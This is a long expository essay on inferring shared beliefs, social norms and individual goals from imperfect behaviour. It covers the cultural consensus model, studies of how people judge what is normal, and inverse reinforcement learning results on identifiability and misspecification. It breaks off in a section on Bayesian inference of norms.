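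The equations have a second solution, in which the competences are −0.9, −0.6 and −0.5. All three villagers would be wrong more often than right, and every answer in the key would be reversed. They would still agree at the same rates, because the product of two competences is unchanged when both are made negative. Romney and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming that nobody has negative competence. The observer at the junction needed a similar assumption to reject the rule that drivers must not stop at red.

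In real data, chance affects the agreement rates. With 40 questions, the 77% in the table would have a standard error of nearly seven percentage points. If Luis and Marta happened to agree on 60% of the questions instead of 65%, the same arithmetic would give Rosa a competence of 1.1, above the maximum possible value of 1. Researchers therefore interview more people and look for the competences that best fit the agreement rates of all the pairs. With 41 informants, they have 820 pairs from which to estimate 41 competences.

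### Students and Spartacus

Romney and colleagues tested the model on questions whose answers they knew. They gave 40 true-or-false statements of general knowledge to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, and estimated each student's competence in two ways, first using only the students' agreement with one another and then by marking the answers. The estimates averaged 0.54 from agreement and 0.49 from marking, and their correlation was 0.93. In two multiple-choice university exams, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89.

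The model also recovered 39 of the 40 answers. The exception was a statement that Burton played Spartacus. Kirk Douglas played him, but most of the students thought the statement was true.

The researchers then chose two good students and two weak ones. From these four, the model recovered 37 of the 40 correct answers. The students had split two against two on ten questions, which a majority vote could not decide, and the model got seven of those right. However, according to the published counts, its answers matched those of one good student on 39 of the 40 questions. That student had already got 36 right, so pooling the four sets of answers added only one correct answer. The main benefit was learning whom to believe, which is still valuable to someone who has no answer key.

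If the assumptions hold, small samples are enough. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 have at least a 95% chance of settling each yes-or-no question correctly with 99% confidence. This appealed to anthropologists, who often have only a few good informants.

### Checking for a single key

With three informants, the anthropologist can nearly always find competences that fit, so the fit is no evidence that the informants share an answer key. A fourth informant allows a check. Suppose Pedro has a competence of 0.4. If everybody shares one key, his products with Rosa and Luis should be 0.36 and 0.24. The first is 1.5 times the second, the same ratio as for Marta's products with them (0.45 and 0.30). If Pedro came from a village with different answers, the ratio would probably be different.

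Researchers use factor analysis to look for this pattern in the whole table of pairs. It measures how much of the variation one underlying quantity explains and how much a second would add. Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, lists the usual criteria. The first factor should be at least three times as large as the second, average competence should be fairly high, and no one's competence should be negative. In the student test, the first factor was about five times as large as the second.

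### Contagion and cold remedies in Guatemala

Susan Weller, one of the three researchers who developed the model, had asked people in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 about 27 diseases. In one task, 24 informants divided the diseases into contagious and non-contagious. In another, 23 informants sorted them by whether they needed hot or cold remedies. Many writers had assumed that people in Latin America shared this hot-cold distinction.

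| | Contagion | Hot and cold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained by the first factor | 69% | 23% |
| Share explained by the second factor | 8% | 20% |
| Average correlation between informants | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The answers about contagion easily met the criteria, with an average competence of 0.82. All 24 informants agreed, for example, that measles was contagious and arthritis was not. The answers about remedies did not fit a single key, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values on the first factor. The researchers analysed the other 12 separately, in case they formed a culture of their own, but their answers did not fit one key either. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent set of shared beliefs about which diseases needed hot or cold remedies. Taking the majority answer for each disease would have hidden this by producing a complete but spurious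 list.

They also reported that the model classified every disease as contagious or not with more than 99.99% confidence. That seems too high for tonsillitis, which 14 informants called contagious and 10 did not. If every informant had the average competence, each answer would shift the odds by a factor of about ten, so a margin of four would give odds of roughly 10,000 to 1 in favour of "contagious". But informants that competent should be right 91% of the time, and the chance of ten or more of the 24 being wrong is only about 1 in 50,000. More plausibly, tonsillitis was a harder question than measles, contrary to the assumption that each informant is equally likely to know the answer to every question. In simulations, Romney and colleagues found that the method as a whole tolerated fairly large differences in difficulty, but they advised against relying too heavily on the answer to any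 one question.

### Shared mistakes and divided villages

The assumption of independent errors matters even more. Suppose Luis and Marta learned about village customs from the same teacher and repeat some of his mistakes. Each is still right, and still agrees with Rosa, as often as before, but they now agree with each other 80% of the time. Rosa's estimated competence then falls from 0.9 to 0.64, while Luis's rises to 0.85 and Marta's to 0.71. When she says yes and they say no, the calculated odds are about 16 to 1 in favour of no. The anthropologist has mistaken agreement that comes from a shared teacher for evidence of knowledge. The same mistake can occur when people rate a language model's answers.

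More informants would not help if they had all learned from the same teacher. If most students believe that Burton played Spartacus, a larger sample will make the wrong answer look more certain. Similarly, in the researchers' own key, the statement that the city Vesuvius destroyed in AD 79 was Herculaneum is marked false, presumably because they had Pompeii in mind, but the eruption destroyed both. The students' consensus matched the key, so this counted as a success in the test.

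An anthropologist can reply that a description of a culture should record shared mistakes. In Guatemala, 17 of the 24 informants classed polio as non-contagious, although the virus passes from person to person. An ethnographer needs that answer to understand why parents don't keep a sick child away from others, though it won't help a doctor judge whether the child is infectious. The reply works well for beliefs, but less well where a group has a standard that its own answers can fail to meet. In the town whose printed table gave 68 + 57 as 115, for example, the model would have returned 115 with near certainty.

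The usual check can also miss a divided group. Suppose two families in a village, equal in size and competence, have the same answers to 80% of the questions and opposite answers to the rest. The first factor is then 80 / 20 = 4 times as large as the second, so the village passes the check. On each disputed question, the model gives everyone the answer of whichever family has more weight in the sample. Romney and colleagues also expect the factors after the first to be small and to decline slowly, which offers some protection. In this village, the second factor would stand out from the third, and a careful researcher would look for the division. If the families disagreed about only two or three questions in a hundred, the division would be much easier to overlook.

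### Whether consensus is culture

Aunger thought these problems reflected a mistake about what culture is. He criticised what he called idealism, the search for the one true description of a group among its members' conflicting reports. He wanted anthropologists to study how ideas pass from person to person, and to describe a group by the whole distribution of its members' beliefs. He called this approach realism, but a realist about norms is closer to what Aunger called an idealist.

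Aunger tested the model on interviews in which 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said which foods they avoided. He repeatedly changed the data in ways he thought ordinary fieldwork might have, for example by leaving out the youngest informants, choosing different questions or recoding the answers. The standard analysis gave significantly different "consensual" beliefs each time, and the competence it assigned to each person depended on whom he grouped them with.

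Some of this variation is harmless. Someone who leaves out the young is describing a different group, and Aunger acknowledged that his recoding broke the unwritten rules of the method. But when he drew random samples of different sizes from a single ethnic group, their answers differed almost as much as those of samples from different groups. This is harder to dismiss, because the model's main appeal was reliable answers from a few informants. Aunger only summarised these results and did not say how many answers had changed, so readers of the article cannot judge how serious the problem was.

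Aunger's other objection is that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a belief to be cultural. He counts a belief as cultural if people learned it from others. In a study by James Boster and Weller, Americans sorted foods into "hot" and "cold" as consistently as people whose culture has an explicit system for doing so. Americans have no such system, and had apparently applied what they knew about spiciness and serving temperature to an unfamiliar task. The hot-cold beliefs of Latin America descend from ancient Greek medicine, so people must have learned them from others, yet informants disagree about them.

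Consistent answers alone do not show that there is anything to know. Defenders of the model can cite Boster's study as independent evidence that agreement reflects knowledge. He asked Aguaruna people in gardens to name the varieties of manioc, a root crop, plant by plant, and those who agreed most with other people also agreed most with their own earlier answers when he asked again. But according to the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade, whom Aunger quotes, people who give the most common answers in word-association tests show the same signs of expertise, although those tests have no right answers.

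Aunger also objects that the inferred description may not fit anybody, and the calculation supports him. An informant with a competence of 0.7 is right 85% of the time and has only about a 1 in 670 chance of matching the answer key on all 40 questions. A realist about norms can accept this, since a country can have laws that no single citizen knows in full. But the realist still has to explain why the weighted answer counts as the group's standard when many members would reject parts of it.

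To find norms, researchers also have to ask the right kind of question. People can share the belief that measles is contagious, but nobody breaks a rule by doubting it. Weller, Romney and a colleague came closer to studying norms when they asked which ways of disciplining children were appropriate, the kind of judgement Frake had wanted ethnographers to describe. They used each person's agreement with the consensus to predict whether the family used corporal punishment. But an informant's opinion that smacking is inappropriate does not show whether anyone would criticise a parent for it.

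### Asking people what is normal

When informants say what is normal in their group, their answers are hard to interpret because people blend the average with the ideal. In the first experiment in Bear and Knobe's *Normality*, 92 people answered questions about 20 topics, such as how many hours of television people watch in a day. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal, and a third said what was normal.

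| Subject | Average | Normal | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 3.03 | 2.34 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 8.43 | 2.75 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.37 | 6.77 | 7.31 |
| Books read a year | 10.07 | 9.90 | 26.15 |
| Minutes a doctor runs late | 17.78 | 18.47 | 3.97 |

For 14 of the 20 topics, the amount people considered normal lay between the average and the ideal. Books and late doctors were among the exceptions, where people seemed to treat the average as normal however far it was from the ideal. Across all the topics, the average predicted the normal amount more strongly than the ideal did, but Bear and Knobe could predict it better using both than using the average alone.

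These subjects were familiar, so people's ideas about them could have come from many sources. In a later experiment, Bear and Knobe made up a hunting tool called a stagnar and showed 302 people 100 pictures of stagnars of various lengths, each for one second. Each picture carried a grade from A to F for how well that stagnar worked. They varied the average length and the length that earned the best grades. Afterwards, some people adjusted a picture until it looked like a normal stagnar, and others until it looked like an average one.

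People's estimates of the "normal" stagnar length shifted towards the ideal length, while their estimates of the "average" length shifted slightly away from it. So they had not simply misremembered the average as closer to the ideal. The effect was far from uniform, with 47% of the normal lengths falling between the average and the ideal, compared with the 33% that Bear and Knobe expected by chance.

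An anthropologist who hears that three hours of television is normal therefore can't tell how much people watch or how much they think they should. The answer could come from an average of four hours and an ideal of about two, or from an average and an ideal that are both three. This is another case of underdetermination, which the consensus model would not resolve. If some informants took "normal" to mean average and others took it to mean ideal, the model might detect two answer keys. But if everyone blended the two meanings in the same way, their answers would agree closely and pass the usual check. They might all say, for instance, that three and a half hours a day was more than normal, even though it was less than they thought people watched.

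The interviewer can avoid much of this by not using the word and instead asking how much television people watch, how much they should watch, and whether anyone would criticise a person who watched more.

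## Inferring one agent's goals from flawed choices

Romney and colleagues could estimate how often each informant was wrong because many informants had answered the same questions. An observer who watches only one person has nobody to compare them with, and must infer from a single set of choices both what the person wants and how well they pursue it. Computer scientists study this problem partly to let machines learn skills from demonstrations and partly to let them learn what people value. They try to infer a goal rather than a rule, but an act can also be a mistake relative to a goal if it serves that goal badly.

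### Why perfect behaviour fits many goals

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem of *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which gives states or actions a numerical score, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In IRL, an observer tries to infer the reward function from an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally, so the observer did not need to allow for mistakes.

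Even this observer can't identify the reward. In the standard setting, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and its *policy* specifies what it does in each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount rate* γ, such as 0.9, so later rewards count for less. Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. The policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, no other action leads to next states that are worth more on average. If every state has a reward of zero, all states are worth the same, so every policy is optimal.

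Excluding this empty solution still leaves a great many others. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by three kinds of change:

- **Scaling:** multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping:** adding a bonus for entering a state and a matching charge for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, walking into a park might earn 9 extra points, and walking out one step later might cost 10. Seen from the gate, the later charge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two cancel.
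- **Redistribution:** moving reward between outcomes that the agent can't choose between. If a drinks machine dispenses tea or coffee at random, a person who gets 4 points from tea and none from coffee will use it just as readily as one who gets 2 from either.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. In *apprenticeship learning*, a machine only has to perform as well as an expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's reward, even though it may never recover that reward. The ambiguity matters when circumstances change. If the office replaces the drinks machine with one that has two buttons, an assistant who fetches the drinks needs to know which reward function was right, and records of the old machine can't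 show that.

### The noisy-choice model

Real people don't always choose what is best for them, so most researchers now add an error model. In the most common one, the *Boltzmann-rational* or noisy-choice model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × reward). For a choice between A and B, this gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B))).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing correctly. When an action has later consequences, the model uses the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking it instead of the immediate reward.

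The observer at the red light could assume that every driver lapses at the same rate. Under the noisy-choice model, by contrast, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 1, if the rewards of two options differ by 1, people choose the worse option 27% of the time, but if the rewards differ by 3, they choose it only 5% of the time.

Now suppose that someone chooses A over B 73% of the time. At least three explanations fit:

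| β | Reward of A minus reward of B | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prefers A and usually chooses it |
| 0.5 | 2 | Prefers A more strongly but chooses more carelessly |
| −1 | −1 | Prefers B and usually chooses the wrong one |

In each row, β times the gap is 1, so the probability of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. More choices between A and B will measure the 73% more precisely but won't show which row is correct. A third option can test the model. If the person also chooses B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts A over C 88% of the time, and a very different figure would be evidence against the model. But a successful prediction wouldn't separate β from the rewards, because only their product affects the choices.

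The first two rows differ only in scale, which doesn't matter to somebody buying this person a present but would matter to somebody deciding whether this person or someone else should have the only A. A buyer who relied on the third row would choose the opposite present. Researchers exclude that row by assuming that β is positive, much as Romney and colleagues assumed that no informant has negative competence.

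Mistakes can also be informative. A perfect chooser always takes A over B, whether A is slightly or vastly better, while a noisy chooser's error rate indicates how large the difference is relative to differences between other options. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that irrational behaviour sometimes makes rewards easier to infer, provided the observer knows the type of irrationality.

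The observer usually doesn't know which mistake the agent made. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Psychologists know that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take, so the first explanation is far more plausible. The noisy-choice model can't use that knowledge, because it treats every departure from the best plan as random.

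### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's errors and goals cannot be inferred together from behaviour alone. They divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy and has to find a pair that produces it. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so the behaviour rules out no reward function.

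Consider a man who smokes every day and wishes he could stop, an example from earlier work on IRL. Most people would say that he values his health and gives in to a craving. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that reproduce everything he does equally well:

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does |
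| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | He dislikes everything he does and always chooses wrongly |
| Fixed: produces the same behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing and behaves like clockwork |

Watching him for longer, or in other places, would not help the observer choose between the three pairs. The proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what he would do in every situation, so all three make identical predictions. They differ on what would help him. An assistant who accepted the first pair would buy him cigarettes, and one who accepted the second would try to stop him doing anything he does.

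If an assistant can't rule out any reward function, no cautious policy will protect it from serious mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, for any policy, there is a reward function under which its expected loss is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose an assistant must choose between two presents, one that the recipient values at 1 and one at −1, without knowing which is which. The wrong choice leaves the recipient 2 points worse off than the right one. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no other method can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

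### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann found that this principle does not rule out the three degenerate pairs, although all three look contrived. They measured the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

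Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program that reproduces the smoker's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long, and that an instruction to apply a planner to a reward takes 100 bits. Any planner-reward pair that fits his behaviour must then take at least 999,900 bits, because otherwise the pair and the instruction would make a shorter program. A programmer can build a degenerate pair by adding a short wrapper to the million-bit program, such as "give 1 point for whatever this program does". If the wrapper takes 200 bits, the degenerate pair is at most 300 bits longer than the simplest possible pair.

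The sensible explanation probably needs much more, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects him and in what circumstances. In experiments on anchoring, for instance, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account would have to include such details and classify each as a bias or a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex than degenerate ones. They can't prove it without a definition of "sensible", and finding one would nearly solve the original problem.

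A separate result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be turned into another by reversing every reward and using a planner that reverses its input before planning as the old one did. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. The new pair takes only a few more bits to describe, so preferring the simpler pair hardly helps to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. This extends the third row of the 73% example to everything a person does.

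Which pair is simplest depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages that can express operations such as reversal briefly. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair, making that pair the simplest, but they would need to know the sensible pair already. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't solve the problem either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not others that divide the complexity more evenly.

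Like dispositionalism about meaning, a limit view of goals has to explain why what someone does when rested should count for more than what they do when tired. The observer in the proof knows how the smoker would behave when rested, well informed and free of cravings, but this behaviour also fits both a reward function and its opposite. This doesn't prove the realist's claim that the smoker has a goal over and above his behaviour, because he may have no single reward function.

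### Normative assumptions

People still judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from observation alone. They propose giving a machine a few of these assumptions and letting it infer the rest.

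The online essay *Normative assumptions* considers what these might be, including the assumption that people's stated regrets are accurate. The smoker's complaints would then be evidence that smoking is a mistake by his own standards. Without the assumption, his complaints are just more behaviour, which the anti-rational planner explains as easily as it explains the smoking.

Another candidate is a view about which circumstances are irrelevant to what people value. The essay imagines three versions of an anchoring experiment. In the first, buyers see a random number before they make an offer. In the second, the seller insults some buyers and compliments others beforehand. In the third, the seller does the same and the whole exchange is broadcast to the world. The offers change by the same amount in each version. The essay classes the first change as a bias and the third as perfectly rational,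 with the second in between, because we think people care about being humiliated in public but not about random numbers.

Knowing how somebody reached a decision might help as well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She might stay in the game because she wants the money and the odds favour her, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and takes his confidence as a sign that he will win. If we could read her reasoning, we could see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would still need to know which processes in her brain represented cards and which represented confidence, and interpreting those raises the same kind of problem.

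Opponents of this remedy can object that normative assumptions vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann use these findings to show that human judgements of rationality are complex, but the findings also make it unclear whose assumptions a machine should have. *Normative assumptions* admits that people's values are inconsistent and that cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently.

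The assumptions are also hard to check independently. If people lie about their values, engineers might train a machine on known lies, but whoever labels the lies may be biased too. A comment on the essay makes a similar point about the *money pump*, a series of trades that makes someone with inconsistent preferences steadily poorer. A person who enjoyed the trades would be paying for entertainment, so falling for a money pump doesn't by itself prove irrationality, though economists often treat it as proof. We can judge the entertainment explanation unlikely only if we already have a view about what people enjoy.

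A machine might not need a formal definition of a goal. Children learn what "wanting" means from ordinary examples, and a machine could do the same with enough labelled ones. This seems a promising way to build a useful machine, but it doesn't refute the theorem, since the people who label the examples supply the normative assumptions. It also works best for familiar cases, and the labels would give less guidance about whether someone "really" wants something she pursues only right after seeing an advertisement for it.

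### Building in known biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had already added particular biases to the noisy-choice model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). One was *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a delay of d steps divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

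The same pattern can explain why a person sets out for one restaurant and eats at another. Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10, a doughnut is worth 6, and k = 1. The doughnut shop is four steps away, and the café is six steps away on the same road.

| Where the person is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 / 5 = 1.2 | 10 / 7 ≈ 1.4 |
| At the doughnut shop | 6 / 1 = 6 | 10 / 3 ≈ 3.3 |

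A *naive* person doesn't foresee the change, heads for the café and ends up with a doughnut. A *sophisticated* one foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues also allowed for false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. Given the route, their program calculated the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise.

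In one test, the program was given three trips. Two ended at a doughnut shop, and the third took the long route to the café. The program calculated a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and could account for the long walk only as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

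That is 27 people out of 50, too close to an even split to show that most people would favour the café, but it does suggest that many of them weren't simply counting meals. The other experiments support this. Among 120 people who knew that the traveller was well informed and had seen earlier signs of a preference for the café, the highest-rated explanations were giving in to temptation and avoiding it. When 71 other people wrote their own explanations without this information, they more often mentioned false beliefs or a liking for a particular shop. The program also ranked those explanations above temptation.

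However, the traveller was imaginary, so the experiments tested the program against human judgement rather than against a real person's goals. They show that the program shares some of the normative assumptions people use in a simple, familiar setting. Evans and colleagues name alternatives to this standard as a priority for later work. Their approach also requires somebody to list the possible biases in advance, and people may have biases that no psychologist has described.

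### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such a list by training a neural network to imitate the person's planner. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they added two assumptions. The first was that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. For the second, they tried two alternatives. In one, the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks and can learn the planner from those. In the other, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to rational, so the network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts its planner and its estimates of the rewards together.

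They tested both versions on simulated agents moving around 14 × 14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six agents made no random errors. One was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically, one looked only a short way ahead, and two were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations and had to infer the rewards. Shah and colleagues then planned the best route for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected. Averaging their published results for the two kinds of agent gives these figures:

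| Method | Agents without noise | Noisy agents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes noisy choices | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts near optimal, then learns both | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes optimal choices | 96% | 48% | 72% |

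Learning the biases did better on average than assuming either standard model, but the networks planned imperfectly. For an optimal agent, the exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward, while the network that learned from known rewards recovered only 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The table gives a slightly different impression, since the exact calculation performed very well on biased agents and badly on noisy ones. Its main weakness was ignoring random error, so a fairer comparison would use an exact calculation that allowed for noise.

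A variation without the near-optimal start illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem most clearly. When the network learned the planner and the rewards together from nothing, its inferred rewards led to routes that collected 3% of the maximum reward. When it alternated between learning one and the other, the figure was −4%, meaning penalties outweighed rewards. The networks could still predict what the agents did. In new grids with the same rewards, the version that collected 3% predicted an optimal agent's moves 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. Accurate prediction therefore did not show that a network had found the right goals. Inferring the goals also required an assumption about rationality that the data had not supplied.

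The test was limited to demonstrations by programs that had one bias each and whose true rewards the researchers knew. A person may plan carefully at work and carelessly at home, which would violate the assumption that the same planner applies throughout.

### How much a wrong error model matters

Every error model is wrong to some extent, so researchers have asked whether a slightly wrong one leads to a slightly wrong goal or a completely different one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a result for each possibility. The first is a proof that, when actions can vary continuously, an error model can be arbitrarily close to how people really choose and still lead to an inferred reward whose squared distance from the true one is more than half the largest possible.

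The proof relies on people having contrived biases. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 23.417 degrees, and an observer concludes that she likes warm rooms. Unknown to the observer, people who like cold rooms are unusually likely to choose settings within a billionth of a degree of 23.417. This bias affects so few settings that it barely changes how people choose overall, but it makes the observed setting much stronger evidence that she likes cold rooms. Hong and colleagues argued that real people are unlikely to have biases at exactly the points where somebody happens to observe them.

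The second theorem excludes such quirks by assuming strong log-concavity, which means, roughly, that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence halves this bound, so a more accurate model of people's choices gives a tighter guarantee about their goals.

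Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated agents and on ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft to a landing pad. The program had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed they played near-optimally could mistake the crash site for the target. The researchers built a model of how these people played and gradually mixed it into the near-optimal model. The error shrank as they included more of the human model.

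This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The unknown reward was a single number, the pad's horizontal position. The researchers also moved their model directly towards the correct one, but in practice someone improving a model doesn't know which direction that is. Partly correcting one bias could make the inference worse if that bias had been cancelling out another.

Skalse and Abate (2022) examined which errors each standard model can tolerate without changing its conclusion. A model that assumes optimal choices tolerates none. If the observer only needs to know which policies are best, the noisy-choice model tolerates any pattern of error in which the best action is still the most common one in every state. Scattered mistakes, like those in Ada's long sums and in most of what Simon's parents signed, are therefore harmless. The model does not tolerate the smoker's error, because the action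 he takes most often is the one he regrets.

If the observer needs the complete ranking of policies, the noisy-choice model is robust only to a wrong value of β, and only if the true value is positive. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds that the model is robust to a wrong β. Suppose instead that a man picks the better of two options 88% of the time, whatever is at stake. An observer who assumes noisy choice with β = 1 will infer a reward gap of ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2, for every pair. If the man chooses between two biscuits and then between two operations, the observer will correctly infer which biscuit is better and which operation is safer, but will wrongly conclude that the two choices matter equally.

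None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate. Suppose a child takes one biscuit today instead of two tomorrow. An observer who assumes a discount rate of 0.9 a day will infer that she values two biscuits less than 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, times as much as one, and so has little use for a second. But if her real discount rate is 0.4, she may value two biscuits twice as much as one and still take one today because she is impatient, since 0.4 × 2 is less than 1. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount rate more or less arbitrarily. Their criterion was strict, though, as they counted any change in the best policies as a failure, however small.

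In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the size of the errors and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measured error, because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same act are close together but lead to opposite behaviour, while rewards of 1 and 1,000 are far apart and may lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data rarely provide, and leave it unclear how often the log-concavity condition holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations and give a simple navigation problem in which the condition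 fails.

The two sets of theorems are compatible, because one describes what can go wrong in general and the other assumes a helpful condition. Which one applies in practice depends on the biases people have. In Chan, Critch and Dragan's simulations, wrongly assuming noisy choice did far more damage than the irrational behaviour itself. One of their agents could see only a few steps ahead, so it went to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further off. An observer who assumed noisy choice took this as evidence that the distant reward wasn't much better. Short-sightedness is common, unlike a weakness for 23.417 degrees, so the pessimistic results seem relevant to real people as well as to contrived examples.

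### From one person's goals to a group's rules

Someone observing a group faces the same reversal. If people in a town shout at drivers who run red lights, that seems to count against the absurd rule that drivers must not stop at red. But someone could still defend the rule by saying that people in this town shout at drivers who obey it. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that a shout expresses disapproval. That is the same kind of normative assumption as taking the smoker's regret at face value, although few people would dispute it.

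In one respect, a group's rules are easier to infer than a person's goals. It is unclear whose idea of rationality we should use to decide what the smoker really wants. But an anthropologist studying the rules on Truk can use the islanders' own view of what counts as a mistake, an excuse or an exception, because that view is part of what the anthropologist is trying to describe. The islanders also express this view in public when they forgive one person and criticise another for the same act.

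The reward function itself carries over less well, because it combines a rule with everything else a person cares about. Suppose a driver stops at red 95% of the time on ordinary days and 60% of the time when she is taking somebody to hospital. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the reward gap in favour of stopping falls from about 2.9 to 0.4. The gap measures how much stopping matters to her compared with her other concerns that day. The rule may still apply in emergencies or may make an exception for them, and we can't tell which from the size of the gap. Similarly, Hart's man who has bribed the police has a duty to report for military service, but his choices would reveal no reward for doing so.

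Treating the group as one large agent can also misrepresent its members. If half of them choose A 95% of the time and the other half choose it 5% of the time, the group chooses A half the time. IRL would then infer that the group is completely indifferent between A and the alternative, though none of its members are. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

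Even a method that combined everyone's goals fairly could miss the norm. If the passengers at the bus stop queue only because each wrongly believes the others want a queue, their combined wishes would favour not queueing, yet anyone who pushed in would still anger the others. This is one reason some researchers build artificial agents that infer rules directly and compare them with agents that infer rewards.

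## Artificial agents that learn a community's rules

An agent that infers rules from behaviour has to distinguish them from personal tastes. If a customer in an unfamiliar cafeteria carries her tray to a rack at the far end of the room, there may be a rule about returning trays, or she may just like tidying up. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, treat norms and desires as competing explanations for the same act. Because a norm applies to everyone in the room, while each person has their own desires, an observer can combine evidence about the norm from many people.

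### Three trays

Suppose that one customer in five likes returning trays, and that customers return them at these invented rates:

| | Customers who like returning trays | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| No norm | 90% | 10% |
| Norm | 95% | 70% |

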